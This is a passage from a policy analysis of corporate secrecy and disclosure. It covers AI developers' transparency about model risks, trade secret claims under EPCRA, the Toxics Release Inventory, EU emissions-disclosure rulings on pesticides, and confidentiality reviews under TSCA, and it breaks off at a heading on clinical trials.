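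Competition is a poor explanation for the gaps that matter most for risk. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only four evaluated risks before release and published the results at release. Three published evidence of how well their safeguards worked, and none disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. If rivals could exploit test results, companies would have most reason to hide capability scores, yet nearly all of them publish those. Wan and colleagues suggest a simpler reason, which is that capability results help sell the model, whereas risk results could invite lawsuits.

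The Index is a rough guide to hidden danger, because disclosing water use counts for as much as disclosing risk evaluations. IBM's score of 95 doesn't prove that frontier developers could publish as much without loss, because IBM had less to protect. It put the cost of one of its Granite models at about $10 million, a small fraction of what a frontier model costs. The Index found that developers were most opaque about compute for the models thought to have used the most. The models it scored, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, also have newer successors.

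### Harmless facts that add up

In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons for leaving out the model's size, training compute and data. Anthropic has since answered the Index on 27 indicators with the same stock sentence, which said that the information was proprietary. Google argued more specifically that the number of calculations used in training might be harmless on its own, but that others could combine it with the number of parameters, the architecture and a summary of the training data to "triangulate even more specifics of our approach".

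AI21's own figures show how this can work. In 2024 the company disclosed that training had taken 6.00 × 10²³ operations and that its corpus held 1.2 trillion tokens, the words and fragments of words that a model reads. A common rule of thumb for a standard language model is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters (the weights) and D the number of tokens. Rearranging gives

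N ≈ (6.00 × 10²³) ÷ (6 × 1.2 × 10¹²) ≈ 83 billion.

A competitor with those two figures could therefore estimate a third, assuming the model had an ordinary design and was trained on each token once. AI21 disclosed neither figure in 2025.

Suarez and Haie (2025) make the same argument about mandatory disclosure in *How to Keep Trade Secrets Secret When Regulators Expect AI Transparency*. They are lawyers who advise companies, and they warn that several datasets, each disclosed under a legal duty, could together reveal a company's training sets or algorithms. They give no example of a company that lost a secret this way, but the arithmetic above makes the worry credible.

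This is a good argument for withholding some facts about how a company built its model, but a weak one for withholding facts about safety, because the equation does not include a safeguard's failure rate. Even for compute, a company can often publish a range. If AI21 had said only that it used between 10²³ and 10²⁴ operations, the estimate would have ranged from 14 billion to 139 billion parameters, which would not help a rival much. Almost any fact could be combined with something, so a company that relies on this argument should have to say, at least to a regulator, what the other facts are and what they would reveal together. Google did this in part.

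A related reply is that details reveal a company's research direction. A new safety test may well give rivals a hint of what the company expects to build. Yet nine of the 13 companies in the Index published a roadmap of forthcoming models or features. Those nine evidently don't mind rivals knowing their general direction, though they may have good reason to keep their methods and timing secret.

Some rivals also tell each other about risks. An issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body whose members include Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, describes its continuing work on information sharing. NIST's slides for a government workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), define such sharing as an ongoing exchange of "safety-relevant knowledge" among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. A developer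 that has shared a finding with its closest competitors can no longer cite them as a reason to keep it from the public. It might still want to keep the finding from companies outside the group, or from attackers.

### Ways of keeping risks out of sight

A company may have reasons for silence unrelated to competition. *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development* (Ezell and Bucknall, 2025) draws on the history of the tobacco, pharmaceutical and chemical industries to classify the ways AI developers could obstruct knowledge of risks. The four categories are influencing which research happens and how (information generation), controlling who sees the results (information visibility), shaping how much people trust the evidence (perceived credibility), and avoiding or limiting recognition of the risk (acknowledgment).

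A company can avoid publishing a bad result by never creating a record of it. *INDRA* (2026), a paper about a tool for searching corporate archives, reports that tobacco industry lawyers ran seminars on "caution in writing", which can have this effect. The evidence about AI is less clear. When no developer reports the overlap between training data and test questions, an outsider cannot tell whether the companies measured it and withheld the results or never measured it.

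Companies' control over what the public sees is easier to document in the chemical industry, where Solvay's rat studies stayed out of public view for nine years. For AI, company filings with the American securities regulator provide some indirect evidence. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, OReilly and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 7,800 filings that concerned AI and found about two-thirds of them overwhelmingly positive, with no negative news. However, the filings came from many kinds of companies, and a company with nothing bad to report would sound just as positive.

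Tobacco companies also tried to build credibility by coaching witnesses before trials. AI developers can do so less visibly by publishing results without the means of checking them. Wan and colleagues found that only IBM released the code and prompts that would let outsiders repeat its risk evaluation. Readers of other developers' results have to trust the developer or discount what it reports. That leaves room for distortion, though it doesn't prove that any has occurred.

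Solvay's guarded answer about the compounds in the soil is a fair example of acknowledgment from the chemical industry. The AI companies in the Index seem readier to admit risks in general than in a particular product. Nine published a list of the risks they had considered, and four released evaluations with the model.

So the case against AI developers rests mostly on motive, opportunity and the conduct of other industries. The lack of direct proof of concealment is not very reassuring, because much less proof was available against cigarette makers, too, before they were sued. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) observes that frontier developers hold the most complete information about their models' risks, and that litigation brought out the facts about tobacco only after devastating harm to public health.

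Ezell and Bucknall propose seven kinds of remedy, one of which is limiting confidentiality. A rule that overrides trade secrets can only reveal information that already exists, which is presumably why they also consider making companies run experiments. Another option, expanding legal privileges, might encourage staff to investigate problems candidly by keeping what they write out of court. The company would then know more about its risks, but the public might find it harder to learn what the company knew.

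## Narrow exemptions in chemical right-to-know law

On the night of 2 December 1984, about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate escaped from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and drifted over the city, killing thousands of people and injuring hundreds of thousands. Few residents knew what the plant stored, and doctors treated the victims without knowing for certain what gas they had inhaled. Union Carbide made the same chemical at Institute, West Virginia, where a leak of a different substance in August 1985 sent more than a hundred people to hospital. In 1986 Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act (EPCRA).

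Under the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act (EPCRA), a plant must tell state officials, a local planning committee and the fire department which hazardous chemicals it stores. Section 304 requires it to notify officials immediately of a dangerous leak. Under section 313, it also reports each year how much of each listed toxic chemical it has released, and the EPA publishes the figures in the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI). Section 322 lets a company withhold a chemical's specific identity from most of these reports by claiming it as a trade secret.

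### One claim from start to finish

Suppose a dye factory uses an amine, a type of nitrogen compound, that no other dye maker has thought of using, and some of it ends up in the river. The rules for keeping the amine secret are in eCFR's *Trade Secrecy Claims for Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Information* (1988), part of the federal government's online code of regulations. The company may withhold only the "specific chemical identity", which means the name, the registry number and anything else that reveals exactly what the substance is. It must still report how much it stores and how much it releases. (A separate provision lets it ask local officials to keep the storage location confidential.)

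The company replaces the chemical's name with a generic one that describes its structure. The example in EPA's *Instructions for Completing the EPCRA Trade Secret Substantiation Form* (2024) is "Amine compound #1". Someone living downstream can therefore find out that the factory put, say, 900 pounds of Amine compound #1 into the river last year.

To withhold the name, the company has to show four things, which EPA's *EPCRA Section 322* sets out:

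1. It has told nobody except officials, members of the local planning committee, its own employees and people bound by a confidentiality agreement, and it takes reasonable measures to protect the secret.
2. No other federal or state law requires anyone to make the name public.
3. Disclosure would probably do substantial harm to its competitive position.
4. Rivals could not readily discover the chemical by reverse engineering.

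The third condition is narrower than it sounds, because the regulation requires facts showing that competitors are likely to use the information to the company's economic detriment. Losing customers who dislike what goes into the river would not count. Under EPCRA, at least, Solvay's fear of regulators and neighbours would therefore not count as a commercial reason for secrecy. The condition also shows that the secret is usually the company's use of a chemical for a particular purpose. Every chemist in the trade may know the amine without knowing that this company uses it for this purpose, and the company has to explain how a competitor could deduce that from the name.

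The fourth condition covers pollution as well as products. If a rival could cheaply identify the amine in a bottle of river water, the claim would fail. The company must describe what makes this analysis expensive, for example that the chemical is mixed with others.

A company claiming a trade secret sends the EPA two versions of its report and of a six-question form, one complete and one with the secrets removed. State and local authorities get only the second. If the company sends them the complete version by mistake, it loses the claim. A senior official has to sign the form, and the company must justify its claim again with each annual report. The EPA can fine a company for a frivolous claim. EPA's *Trade Secret Claims for Community Right-to-Know and Emergency Planning (Renewal)*, a 2022 filing about the paperwork, estimates that each claim takes 9.5 hours and costs $583, although the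 companies that answered the agency's questions reported between nine minutes and four hours.

The chemical's name becomes confidential as soon as the EPA receives the company's trade secrecy claim. Anyone may then petition the agency to release the name. The petition only has to identify the petitioner and the company and include the public version of the report. The EPA has 30 days to decide whether the claim would be valid if everything in it were true. If so, the company gets another 30 days to supply supporting evidence. The EPA must rule within nine months, and either side can eventually go to court. The review considers only whether the name is really a secret, so a petitioner cannot win by proving that she badly needs it.

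By 2022 the EPA had received only two petitions in the programme's history, one in 1989 and one in 1990, which together challenged eleven trade secrecy claims. It had never opened a review of its own into a claim about stored chemicals, and it had carried out no complex reviews of any kind in the previous three years. *An Environmental FOIA*, an article in the California Law Review, argues that companies can invoke trade secrecy under EPCRA and similar laws with little support. In fact, the form requires a good deal of support, but nobody seems to be checking the answers.

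### Who gets the name anyway

If the factory's tank bursts and the leak is large enough to require a section 304 notice, the company has to name the amine. EPA's *Emergency release notification and trade secret chemicals* confirms that such a notice must reveal the chemical, whatever the company has claimed elsewhere. The name is worth as much to a rival on that day as on any other, so Congress must have thought the danger outweighed the loss. Yet a factory that discharges the same amine steadily under a permit can go on calling it Amine compound #1, even if the yearly total is larger. (What a plant must publish about accidents that have not happened raises a separate question of security.)

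Section 323 gives health professionals three ways to get a chemical name withheld as a trade secret. In an emergency, the company must give the name immediately to a treating doctor or nurse who asks for it, and can request a confidentiality agreement and a written statement of need only afterwards. In ordinary treatment, the doctor must provide both documents first and explain why she suspects exposure and how the name will help. Health professionals who work for a local government, as employees or under contract, can also get the name to measure a community's exposure, monitor its health or study the chemical's effects.

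The confidentiality agreement may limit use of the name to those health purposes and provide legal remedies for a breach. It cannot require the doctor to post a penalty bond, which could have deterred anyone without the backing of a large institution. But a doctor may not share the name, apparently not even with the patient, unless the agreement or the company permits it. A university toxicologist like Jamie DeWitt, who wanted the industry's data on PFAS, could use the third way only if a local government hired her.

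State governors can also request a chemical's secret name, but may share it only with state employees. The EPA decided against giving local planning committees the same access because their members include representatives of industry and the public, which would make the name hard to keep secret. Fire crews therefore learn only the chemical's generic name and whatever hazards the safety data sheet describes, until an emergency notice identifies the chemical.

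The public can learn a secret chemical's known health effects. For a substance in the TRI, the EPA must identify them and add them to the database, and for other secret chemicals the state must give them to anyone who asks. These rules disclose the danger but keep the formula secret, as recommended in the argument about the well owner. She could learn that the substance damages the liver, but without its name she could not ask a laboratory to test her well for it, nor could she search for studies that the state had missed.

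### Few claims and falling releases

Companies filed 849 trade secret claims under EPCRA for the years 2018 to 2020. Of these, 824 concerned stored chemicals and only 25 concerned the TRI, with no more than 13 in any year. About 21,800 facilities report to the TRI, based on EPA figures for 2023. Trade secret claims therefore remove almost nothing from the public record of releases.

The number of EPCRA claims has since risen. PRIA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), a summary of a federal notice, reports that the EPA now expects 55 facilities to spend 7,021 hours a year on claims, up from 2,689 hours, because companies filed more claims for 2023 and 2024. At the agency's usual figure of 9.5 hours per claim, the annual total rises from about 283 claims to about 739, or about 13 per facility.

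The strict exemption's paperwork probably discourages weak claims, but how much this contributes to the low numbers is unknown. Companies claimed some confidentiality in about 95% of new-chemical notices under the Toxic Substances Control Act, according to *Decades of Out of Control CBI* (2025). That comparison can't isolate the exemption's effect, because a chemical that nobody has sold before is much more likely to be secret than one on a published list of pollutants.

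The TRI is still a useful test of what happens when companies must publish unflattering facts and can rarely claim trade secrecy. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton 1995) examined how journalists and investors responded when the EPA first released the figures in 1989. The more pollution a company reported, the more likely newspapers were to write about it. Companies in the study that reported releases lost an average of $4.1 million in stock value on the day the figures came out, though this loss would not qualify as competitive harm under section 322.

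Studies of this kind estimate what a share would have earned without the news, given how the whole market moved, and treat the difference from its actual return as the effect of the news. They then test whether the average difference is too large to be due to chance. Bui (2005), in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, found a mistake in this test. It usually assumes that the companies' results are independent, but the TRI figures for all of them come out on the same day, so a fall in oil prices that morning may lower every oil company's shares together.

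Even a slight tendency to move together matters a great deal. With n companies whose unexplained returns have an average correlation of ρ, and equal variances, the true standard error is larger than the usual one by a factor of

√(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With 400 companies and a correlation of 0.02 (both figures are invented), the factor is √8.98, or about 3. A fall that looked like three standard errors, and so very unlikely to be chance, would be only one. When Bui corrected for this problem in a sample of petroleum companies, the evidence of a loss around TRI release dates was no longer significant. This weakens Hamilton's result but doesn't refute it, since oil refining is only one of the industries he covered. Investors do seem to treat industries differently. *The informational value of Toxics Release Inventory performance* found that they punished chemical companies for higher releases without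 rewarding lower ones, but rewarded electric utilities for lower releases without punishing higher ones.

The evidence on how neighbours respond is also mixed. Bui describes her earlier work with Christopher Mayer, which found no significant effect of reported releases on house prices in Massachusetts. Sanders, an economist at the College of William and Mary, found that additional TRI data led households to revise their beliefs about local pollution.

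Reported releases fell by more than 45% between 1988 and 1994, and the EPA called the programme one of the country's most cost-effective tools for protecting health and the environment. According to EPA (2025), reported releases fell by 54% from 1998 to 2023, while the economy grew by 74%.

Whether disclosure caused the fall is much less clear. Nobody tracked toxic releases nationally before 1987, so there is no earlier trend to compare with. Bui tried to get around this by linking the TRI reports of petroleum refineries to census data on their inputs, output and spending on pollution control. The refineries did become cleaner, and not by switching to unlisted chemicals or making different products. But their toxic air releases rose and fell with ordinary air pollutants such as sulphur oxides, which the government already regulated. Toxic releases were lower where refineries spent more on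 controlling those pollutants, and they also responded to the strictness of local regulation. The equipment refineries installed to meet the older rules apparently removed toxic chemicals as well.

Bui found that refineries had significantly lower toxic emissions relative to their output in states that set specific goals for reducing toxics, and she thought the TRI most likely worked by giving state and local governments data to regulate with. If she is right, the TRI is weaker evidence than its admirers suppose that pressure from investors and shoppers reduces pollution. It is still decent evidence for publishing the figures, because both state officials and the voters who might question their inaction can see them.

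More recent trends have the same problem. According to the EPA (2024), electric utilities drove a decline in air releases. But they had other reasons to emit less, including air pollution rules and the move away from coal. Changes in the reporting rules can also affect the total. It rose by 1% from 2021 to 2022, mainly because of natural gas processors, many of which were reporting for the first time.

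Changes in reporting may also explain part of the fall. Companies supply the TRI figures themselves, and a law that stops them from withholding the figures does not ensure that the figures are accurate. Bui calls the data "riddled with errors" and notes that some facilities reported totals smaller than the sum of their own releases to air, water and land. The first year's figures were widely considered unreliable, and later quality surveys covered only about 50 plants. A company could also report lower releases by switching to a more favorable estimation method, without changing anything at the plant. These problems do not prove that the whole decline was an illusion, and Bui thought the refineries' improvement was real.

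### The European rule on emissions

EPCRA lets the dye factory withhold the name of a chemical it releases into the river, but European law gives the public a stronger claim to that information. The Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty on access to environmental information, allows authorities to protect commercial secrets but requires them to disclose information on emissions that is relevant to protecting the environment. European Union law is stricter. A 2003 directive forbids national authorities to refuse a request about "emissions into the environment" on commercial grounds, and a 2006 regulation requires the EU's own institutions to presume that the public interest in such information overrides commercial interests.

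This is a public-interest override, a rule that opens even genuine trade secrets to the public. Officials do not have to weigh competing interests before applying it, so a company can lose even if it proves that disclosure would ruin it. But like New Jersey's open records law, the override covers only records that an authority holds.

Because the rule was so strict, companies and campaigners fought over what counts as information on emissions. The main cases concerned pesticides. Greenpeace and the Pesticide Action Network asked the European Commission for an assessment of glyphosate, a widely used weedkiller. The Commission withheld passages on the impurities in glyphosate and the composition of products containing it, arguing that competitors could use them to work out how companies made glyphosate. In the Netherlands, a bee protection foundation asked for studies of the insecticide imidacloprid,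 and its maker, Bayer, objected.

In both cases, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held in November 2016 that "emissions" covers any release that is actual or foreseeable under normal or realistic conditions of use. It rejected industry's argument that the word means only what comes out of factories and other installations. Pesticides are meant to be released into the environment when farmers spray them. The public may therefore learn what is released, how much, when and where. It may also see data on the longer-term effects, including residues left on crops and measurements of spray drifting beyond the field, and whatever it needs to check whether the authorities assessed the emissions correctly. This applies whether the data come from a field or a laboratory.

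The Court also set limits. It held that a test using far more of a pesticide than anyone would apply in practice does not concern a foreseeable emission. It overturned a 2013 ruling by the General Court, the EU's lower court, which had ordered disclosure of anything related to emissions in a "sufficiently direct" way. Nearly everything in a pesticide's file is somehow connected to its eventual release, so that standard would have left companies with almost no confidentiality.

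The General Court reheard the glyphosate case and ruled for the Commission in 2018. It reasoned that the EU approves only the active ingredient, while member states later authorise the products, which may differ from those in the EU's file. It therefore found the withheld passages too remote from any foreseeable emission.

In March 2019 the same court ruled for disclosure in two other glyphosate cases. Anthony Tweedale, a campaigner on chemical safety, had asked the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) for two toxicity studies it had used in setting a safe daily intake of glyphosate. Four members of the European Parliament had asked for unpublished studies on whether it causes cancer. EFSA argued that the studies concerned the hazards of the substance, not its emissions. The court replied that farmers had been spraying glyphosate for years, so its emissions were not hypothetical, and that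 people were entitled to know how those emissions might affect them. It also held that a study's purpose mattered more than the laboratory conditions under which it was done.

The 2019 rulings put the boundary in a better place, because the public most needs the studies. The 2018 ruling is harder to defend. An impurity in a weedkiller reaches the field along with the weedkiller and may also be toxic. The better reason for withholding those passages is that the details could reveal the manufacturing process, but the emissions rule was supposed to make that reason irrelevant. A court that dislikes the result of applying the rule has little choice but to decide that the information is not about emissions.

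The companies' more serious complaint was that rivals could use their costly safety studies to get competing products approved. They also argued that forced disclosure violated their property rights and the protection that the TRIPS Agreement gives to data submitted to regulators. The Court of Justice answered in the Bayer case that the legislature had already balanced these interests, and that the Court's reading of the law still left part of the file confidential.

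European pesticide law deals with much of the copying problem in another way. Competitors may read a protected study, but for ten years they generally cannot use it to get approval without the owner's consent. This works less well abroad, where a regulator may accept a study that someone has downloaded. The EU nevertheless expanded disclosure in a 2019 reform of its food safety law, and since March 2021 EFSA has published companies' studies without waiting for a request. Companies can still ask it to withhold manufacturing processes, and publication does not give rivals permission to reuse the data.

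## Checking claims of confidentiality in chemical regulation

Few companies keep a chemical's name secret under EPCRA, which requires them to fill in a form, have a senior official sign it and do so again every year. For most of the first forty years of the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA), the main American law on industrial chemicals, companies could get similar secrecy by doing little more than ticking a box, and most of them did.

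TSCA requires a company to notify the EPA at least 90 days before it makes or imports a new chemical. The company must also send a substantial-risk notice if it learns that one of its chemicals may seriously harm people or the environment. Either kind of notice can include health studies, which Congress meant the public to see. But a company could mark almost anything in a notice as confidential, and the EPA generally had to keep it secret unless the agency challenged the claim and won.

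### How much companies claimed

The most detailed early figures come from Hampshire Research Associates, a consultancy whose 1992 report for the EPA covered filings from 1979 to 1990. Denison's *Worse than we thought* summarised the findings for the Environmental Defense Fund, which was campaigning for tighter rules. GAO, the audit office of Congress, published another figure in 2005, and the EPA Office of Inspector General added two more in *EPA Needs a Coordinated Plan to Oversee Its Toxic Substances Control Act* (2010).

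| Filings with at least one confidentiality claim | Hampshire, 1979–1990 | GAO, 2005 | Inspector General, 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New-chemical notices | over 90% | about 95% | up to 90% |
| Substantial-risk notices | over 25% | no figure | up to 50% |
| Health and safety studies | over 20% | no figure | no figure |

The 2010 figures are one EPA official's estimate. In all the percentages, a notice with one hidden line counts the same as one that is entirely hidden. A narrower measure is how often companies claimed confidentiality for the chemical's identity. *Off the Books*, an analysis of EPA data by the advocacy group EWG, found that they had done so for 13,596 of the 20,403 new chemicals since 1976, or two in three.

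The share of new-chemical notices that claimed the chemical's name as confidential rose from about 70% in 1979–1982 to 92% by 1990. Until 1982 the EPA had required companies to justify these claims when they filed them, and Denison attributes part of the rise to the end of that policy. That can't be the whole explanation, because the policy covered new chemicals and claims in substantial-risk notices rose too, from 15–18% in the mid-1980s to 48% in 1990. Companies had probably noticed that nothing happened to those that made excessive claims.

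### What happened when the EPA asked

In August 1990 the EPA began a programme to question doubtful confidentiality claims. By September 1992 companies had amended or withdrawn more than 600 of them, according to GAO's 1994 report *Toxic Substances Control Act*. One company had hidden both its own name and the chemical's in a substantial-risk notice. Denison recounts the company's explanation, which had nothing to do with competitors: the health effect was "highly unusual", and publicity might cause "premature and possibly unnecessary concern".

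By 2005 the EPA was challenging only about 14 confidentiality claims a year, and companies were withdrawing nearly all of those. That rate can't be generalized to all claims, because the agency picked ones that looked wrong, mostly on health studies, and a company may drop a valid claim to avoid legal fees. Still, a company's confidentiality label was poor evidence that the information was secret. The Inspector General found that some information labeled confidential was already in the companies' own advertising.

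A company was also unlikely to have its claim challenged, and it faced no penalty if it lost. The EPA received about 1,500 new-chemical notices a year, and at GAO's rate of 95%, about 1,425 of them would have contained a confidentiality claim. Even if all 14 challenges had concerned those notices, the chance of a challenge would have been about one in a hundred.

EPA staff faced criminal penalties for wrongly disclosing confidential information. To challenge a company's confidentiality claim, they had to ask the company for its reasons, assess them, persuade the agency's lawyers and then wait 30 days in case the company sued. The agency guarded the files much like documents classified "secret", with locked rooms and computers that staff had to wipe after use. Staff understandably erred towards secrecy. At one point the EPA discovered that it had been withholding information on 530 chemicals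 even though no company had asked it to.

This kept the information from other officials as well as the public. Most states had no access to it, but Illinois regulators got access for a study with the companies' cooperation. They used the TSCA data to identify highly toxic substances that belonged in emergency plans. They also found possible breaches of state law, where companies had told the EPA things they should also have told the state.

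In 1994, the EPA proposed requiring companies to justify many confidentiality claims when filing them. Claims would also have lapsed unless companies renewed them. *TSCA §14-Protection of Confidential Information* records that industry strongly opposed the proposal and that the EPA never finalised it.

### The 2016 reform, step by step

Congress amended TSCA in June 2016. Suppose the dye factory now sells its amine to other manufacturers and wants to keep the amine's name out of the EPA's public files.

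A company claiming confidentiality under TSCA must state, when it files, that the claim meets four conditions close to EPCRA's. It must also substantiate the claim, and EPA's *Frequent Questions about TSCA CBI* warns that a bare assertion of lost competitive advantage is not enough. An authorised official certifies that the statement and the supporting facts are true. The company then supplies a generic name, as it would under EPCRA.

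Some confidentiality claims need no substantiation, including those for the full recipe of a mixture and for the name of a chemical that nobody has yet offered for sale. The second exemption is broadly sensible, since an unsold chemical is unlikely to be in anyone's drinking water. It ends once the chemical goes on the market.

For a chemical on the market, the EPA must rule on every claim to hide the name, within 90 days. For other kinds of information it must review a representative sample of at least 25%, which it does by taking every fourth submission that contains such a claim. If it rejects a claim, it gives the company 30 days' notice before publishing, and the company can go to court. If it accepts a claim for a name, it assigns the chemical a unique identifier, so that an outsider can at least tell which documents concern the same undisclosed substance. (Most claims now also expire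 after ten years unless the company renews them.)

EPA's *Confidential Business Information Claims Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (2023) notes that the reform widened access for people who can promise confidentiality. State, local and tribal governments can ask for secret information to administer or enforce a law. Doctors and nurses can get it on much the same terms as under EPCRA, and in an emergency poison control centres and first responders can ask too. Including first responders matters because under EPCRA a fire crew gets only a chemical's generic name until the factory issues an emergency notice.

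In 2005, companies told GAO that they could accept state access to confidential information if there were adequate safeguards. They are more wary of disclosure in litigation. Mondaq's *EPA Prepares for TSCA CBI Sunset Amid Industry Concerns and Litigation* describes a suit that Arkema, a chemical manufacturer, filed in March 2026 to stop the EPA from handing over confidential parts of the company's new-chemical notices under a disclosure order. Arkema argues that the order is too broad and its protective terms too weak.

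### What the reviews have found

EPA's *Statistics for the TSCA CBI Review Program* covers cases received up to 1 April 2025. The table lists its totals alongside earlier ones, two of which come from copies kept by the law firm Bergeson & Campbell.

| Cases received from June 2016 to | Approved | Denied | Partly approved | Share denied outright |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | 523 | 5 | 34 | 1% |
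| June 2020 | 882 | 602 | 97 | 38% |
| October 2024 | 6,333 | 2,846 | 1,050 | 28% |
| April 2025 | 6,483 | 3,042 | 1,168 | 28% |

The first row leaves out ten denials that companies could still appeal. The EPA changed how it counted cases in 2021, so the later rows are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones, but the jump in denials between 2019 and 2020 came before that change. It is more plausible that the EPA got stricter or reached a batch of weak claims than that companies' claims got much worse in twelve months.

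The EPA's published reasons for its decisions don't help much in checking confidentiality claims. The Environmental Defense Fund looked at an early set of decisions, in which the EPA had approved 97.8% of claims in whole or in part, and found the same sentence repeated 608 times, to the effect that the company had adequately supported its claims.

By April 2025 the EPA had denied, at least in part, 39% of the confidentiality cases it had decided. Companies had been required to substantiate and certify most of these claims, so the older, unsupported claims were presumably no better. A denial does not necessarily mean that a company was hiding a danger or acting in bad faith, because it may have had a legitimate secret but filed too few facts to support it.

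The agency is also behind. Of 25,027 cases, it had decided 10,693 and closed another 6,814 without needing to decide, which leaves about 7,500. (Its table lists the backlog as 17,364, apparently because a footnote mark was printed in front of 7,364.) In the six months to April 2025, it decided fewer than 500 cases and received nearly 2,000 new ones. Part of the growth in late 2024 came from a reporting round held every four years. The EPA must also review older claims for chemicals still in use, and it extended its deadline for those from February 2024 to February 2026.

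The 25% sample has a different weakness. Say a company makes an unjustified claim that is worth V to it if nobody checks. Preparing the claim costs c. The EPA reviews one such claim in four and always spots a bad one, in which case the company loses the secret and pays a fine of F. The company expects to gain

0.75V − c − 0.25F,

so it will be deterred only if

F > 3V − 4c.

If secrecy is worth $100,000 to a company, a claim costs the $583 that the EPA estimates for an EPCRA claim, and one claim in four is checked, the fine has to exceed about $298,000 to deter overclaiming. With no fine, a company that overclaims keeps its secret three times in four and loses only the $583 the fourth time. Certification helps if officials fear prosecution for a knowing falsehood, but they can make a weak claim without lying. Checking one claim in four is a good way to find out how often companies overclaim,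 but it does little about overclaims among the unchecked claims.

### Can a health study hide the chemical's name?

TSCA treats health and safety studies differently from other business information and does not protect them from disclosure, even if they would be useful to competitors. The definition of these studies is broad and includes toxicology, studies of exposed workers and the underlying data. EPA's *CBI Claims and Reviews Under TSCA* sets out two exceptions, for information that would disclose how a company makes or processes a chemical and for information that would disclose the proportion of each ingredient in a mixture.

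The EPA's 2023 rule also lists information that may appear in a study report without being part of the study. A company can still seek confidentiality for its own name, its internal product codes, the names of laboratory staff and its marketing plans. Some commenters wanted a longer list, while others said that any list was inconsistent with the statute. The EPA's test was whether information forms the basis of the study or is needed to interpret it. That test seems right for the names of laboratory staff but less obviously right for the company's name, because a toxicologist can interpret a rat study without knowing who paid for it but would probably want to know.

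The longer dispute has been over whether companies can keep a chemical's name secret in health and safety studies. According to EPA's *Confidential Business Information under TSCA*, the agency announced in 2010 that it would generally stop allowing this. Its regulations define the chemical's identity as part of the study.

Industry answered that a chemical's identity is not an essential part of a report on its hazards. A reader can learn from a report on "Amine compound #1" that the substance damages the liver, and at what dose. The name adds little to that finding and may help a rival copy the product. A skilled chemist may even guess the manufacturing process from the molecule, in which case publishing the name would defeat one of the statutory exceptions.

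The EPA replied that Congress had not meant to limit what people could do with information from a health study, even if some companies found the use undesirable (quoted in Environmental Defense Fund, 2010). The Inspector General pointed out that health data are of limited value if nobody knows which chemical they describe. Without the chemical's name, other scientists can't repeat the experiment or compare it with their own, and a well owner can't ask a laboratory to look for the compound.

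Industry has the better argument in one kind of case, when a chemical's name reveals the process. The 2016 amendments recognise this by allowing molecular structures to stay secret if they disclose a process. But the company has to show this for the particular chemical, because many molecules can be made in several ways. If a substance is already on the public inventory, its name is not a secret. As with EPCRA claims, the secret is that this company uses it, and the EPA's rule already lets the company ask to withhold its own name from the study. That compromise would satisfy most toxicologists, but it would be less useful in West Deptford, where the neighbours needed to connect a compound with a plant.

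### Self-declared secrets in fracking

In fracking, oil and gas companies pump water, sand and chemicals into rock to free trapped fuel. Since 2011 many American operators have listed the chemicals used in each well on FracFocus, a public website run by two organisations of state officials. A company can enter "proprietary" or "trade secret" in place of a chemical's name. States differ in whether they require the company to justify the entry, and the website's managers don't check these claims.

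In 2015 the EPA published an analysis of more than 39,000 of these reports. Companies had withheld 11% of the ingredients, which sounds modest, but more than 70% of the reports withheld at least one. The two figures are easy to reconcile. If a fluid has 14 ingredients and each has an 11% chance of being secret, the chance that at least one is secret is

1 − 0.89¹⁴ = 0.80.

The actual share is a little lower, presumably because secret ingredients tend to appear together. The higher figure is more relevant to someone living near a well, since a single unnamed ingredient can leave her unsure what to test for.

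Kate Konschnik and Archana Dayalu, then at Harvard, later examined about 96,000 reports filed up to April 2015 and calculated that companies had withheld 16.5% of ingredients. So the rate rose as companies got used to the system, as it had under TSCA. They also found that companies withheld far less when they listed all the chemicals in the fluid together, without showing which belonged to which commercial product. A supplier's secret is often the combination of chemicals in a product, and a single list lets neighbours see which chemicals are in the fluid without revealing that combination to rivals. The companies that chose this format may also have had less to hide, which could explain some of the difference.

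These rates measure how often companies claimed secrecy, but they can't measure how often the claims were justified, because nobody outside each company has seen the names it withheld.

### Judging a secret nobody has seen

In *Trade Secrecy's Information Paradox*, the law professors Buccafusco, Masur and Varadarajan think this difficulty is built into trade secret law. They compare it with the economist Kenneth Arrow's puzzle that a buyer can't tell what information is worth until she has seen it, and then she no longer needs to pay. Intellectual property solves Arrow's puzzle by letting the seller show the information without losing the rights to it. Trade secrecy has a similar problem but can't solve it that way. A seller needs to convince only one buyer, who can sign a confidentiality agreement, while a dispute about fracking fluid or the flight controls of the Boeing 737 MAX may require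 many independent people to examine the information.

The legal tests for a trade secret don't cover whether it conceals a danger, and neither do the 10,693 decisions under TSCA. An EPA reviewer asks whether disclosure would hurt the company's competitive position, and can correctly approve a claim without learning whether the chemical is dangerous.

Denison reports that the Hampshire study favoured a fee for each confidentiality claim, which would deter careless claims and pay for checking the rest. But a fee is also only a partial solution, because a company that would not pay $1,000 to hide an unremarkable ingredient would certainly pay it to hide a study that would put off its customers. EPCRA's low number of claims therefore means less paperwork, but it does not prove that the remaining claims are justified.

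Buccafusco, Masur and Varadarajan consider disclosure bonds, criminal penalties and a large increase in regulatory oversight to be incomplete solutions. They conclude that piecemeal limits on secrecy, designed for particular settings, are the most workable course, at least for now. The EPA's backlog supports their view of oversight. Penalties raise F in the calculation above, but someone still has to find a bad claim before anyone can punish it.

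TSCA's rule on health studies is a limit of this kind. It avoids much of the paradox because the law makes the studies public whether their results are reassuring or alarming, so nobody has to judge the results first. Someone still has to enforce the rule, though. During the 1980s, companies claimed confidentiality in more than a fifth of health studies, and the EPA mostly let them. But enforcing a rule about categories is much easier than judging results, because a clerk can usually recognize a toxicology report without knowing what it means for people exposed to the chemical.

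## Separating safety results from commercial detail in clinical trials

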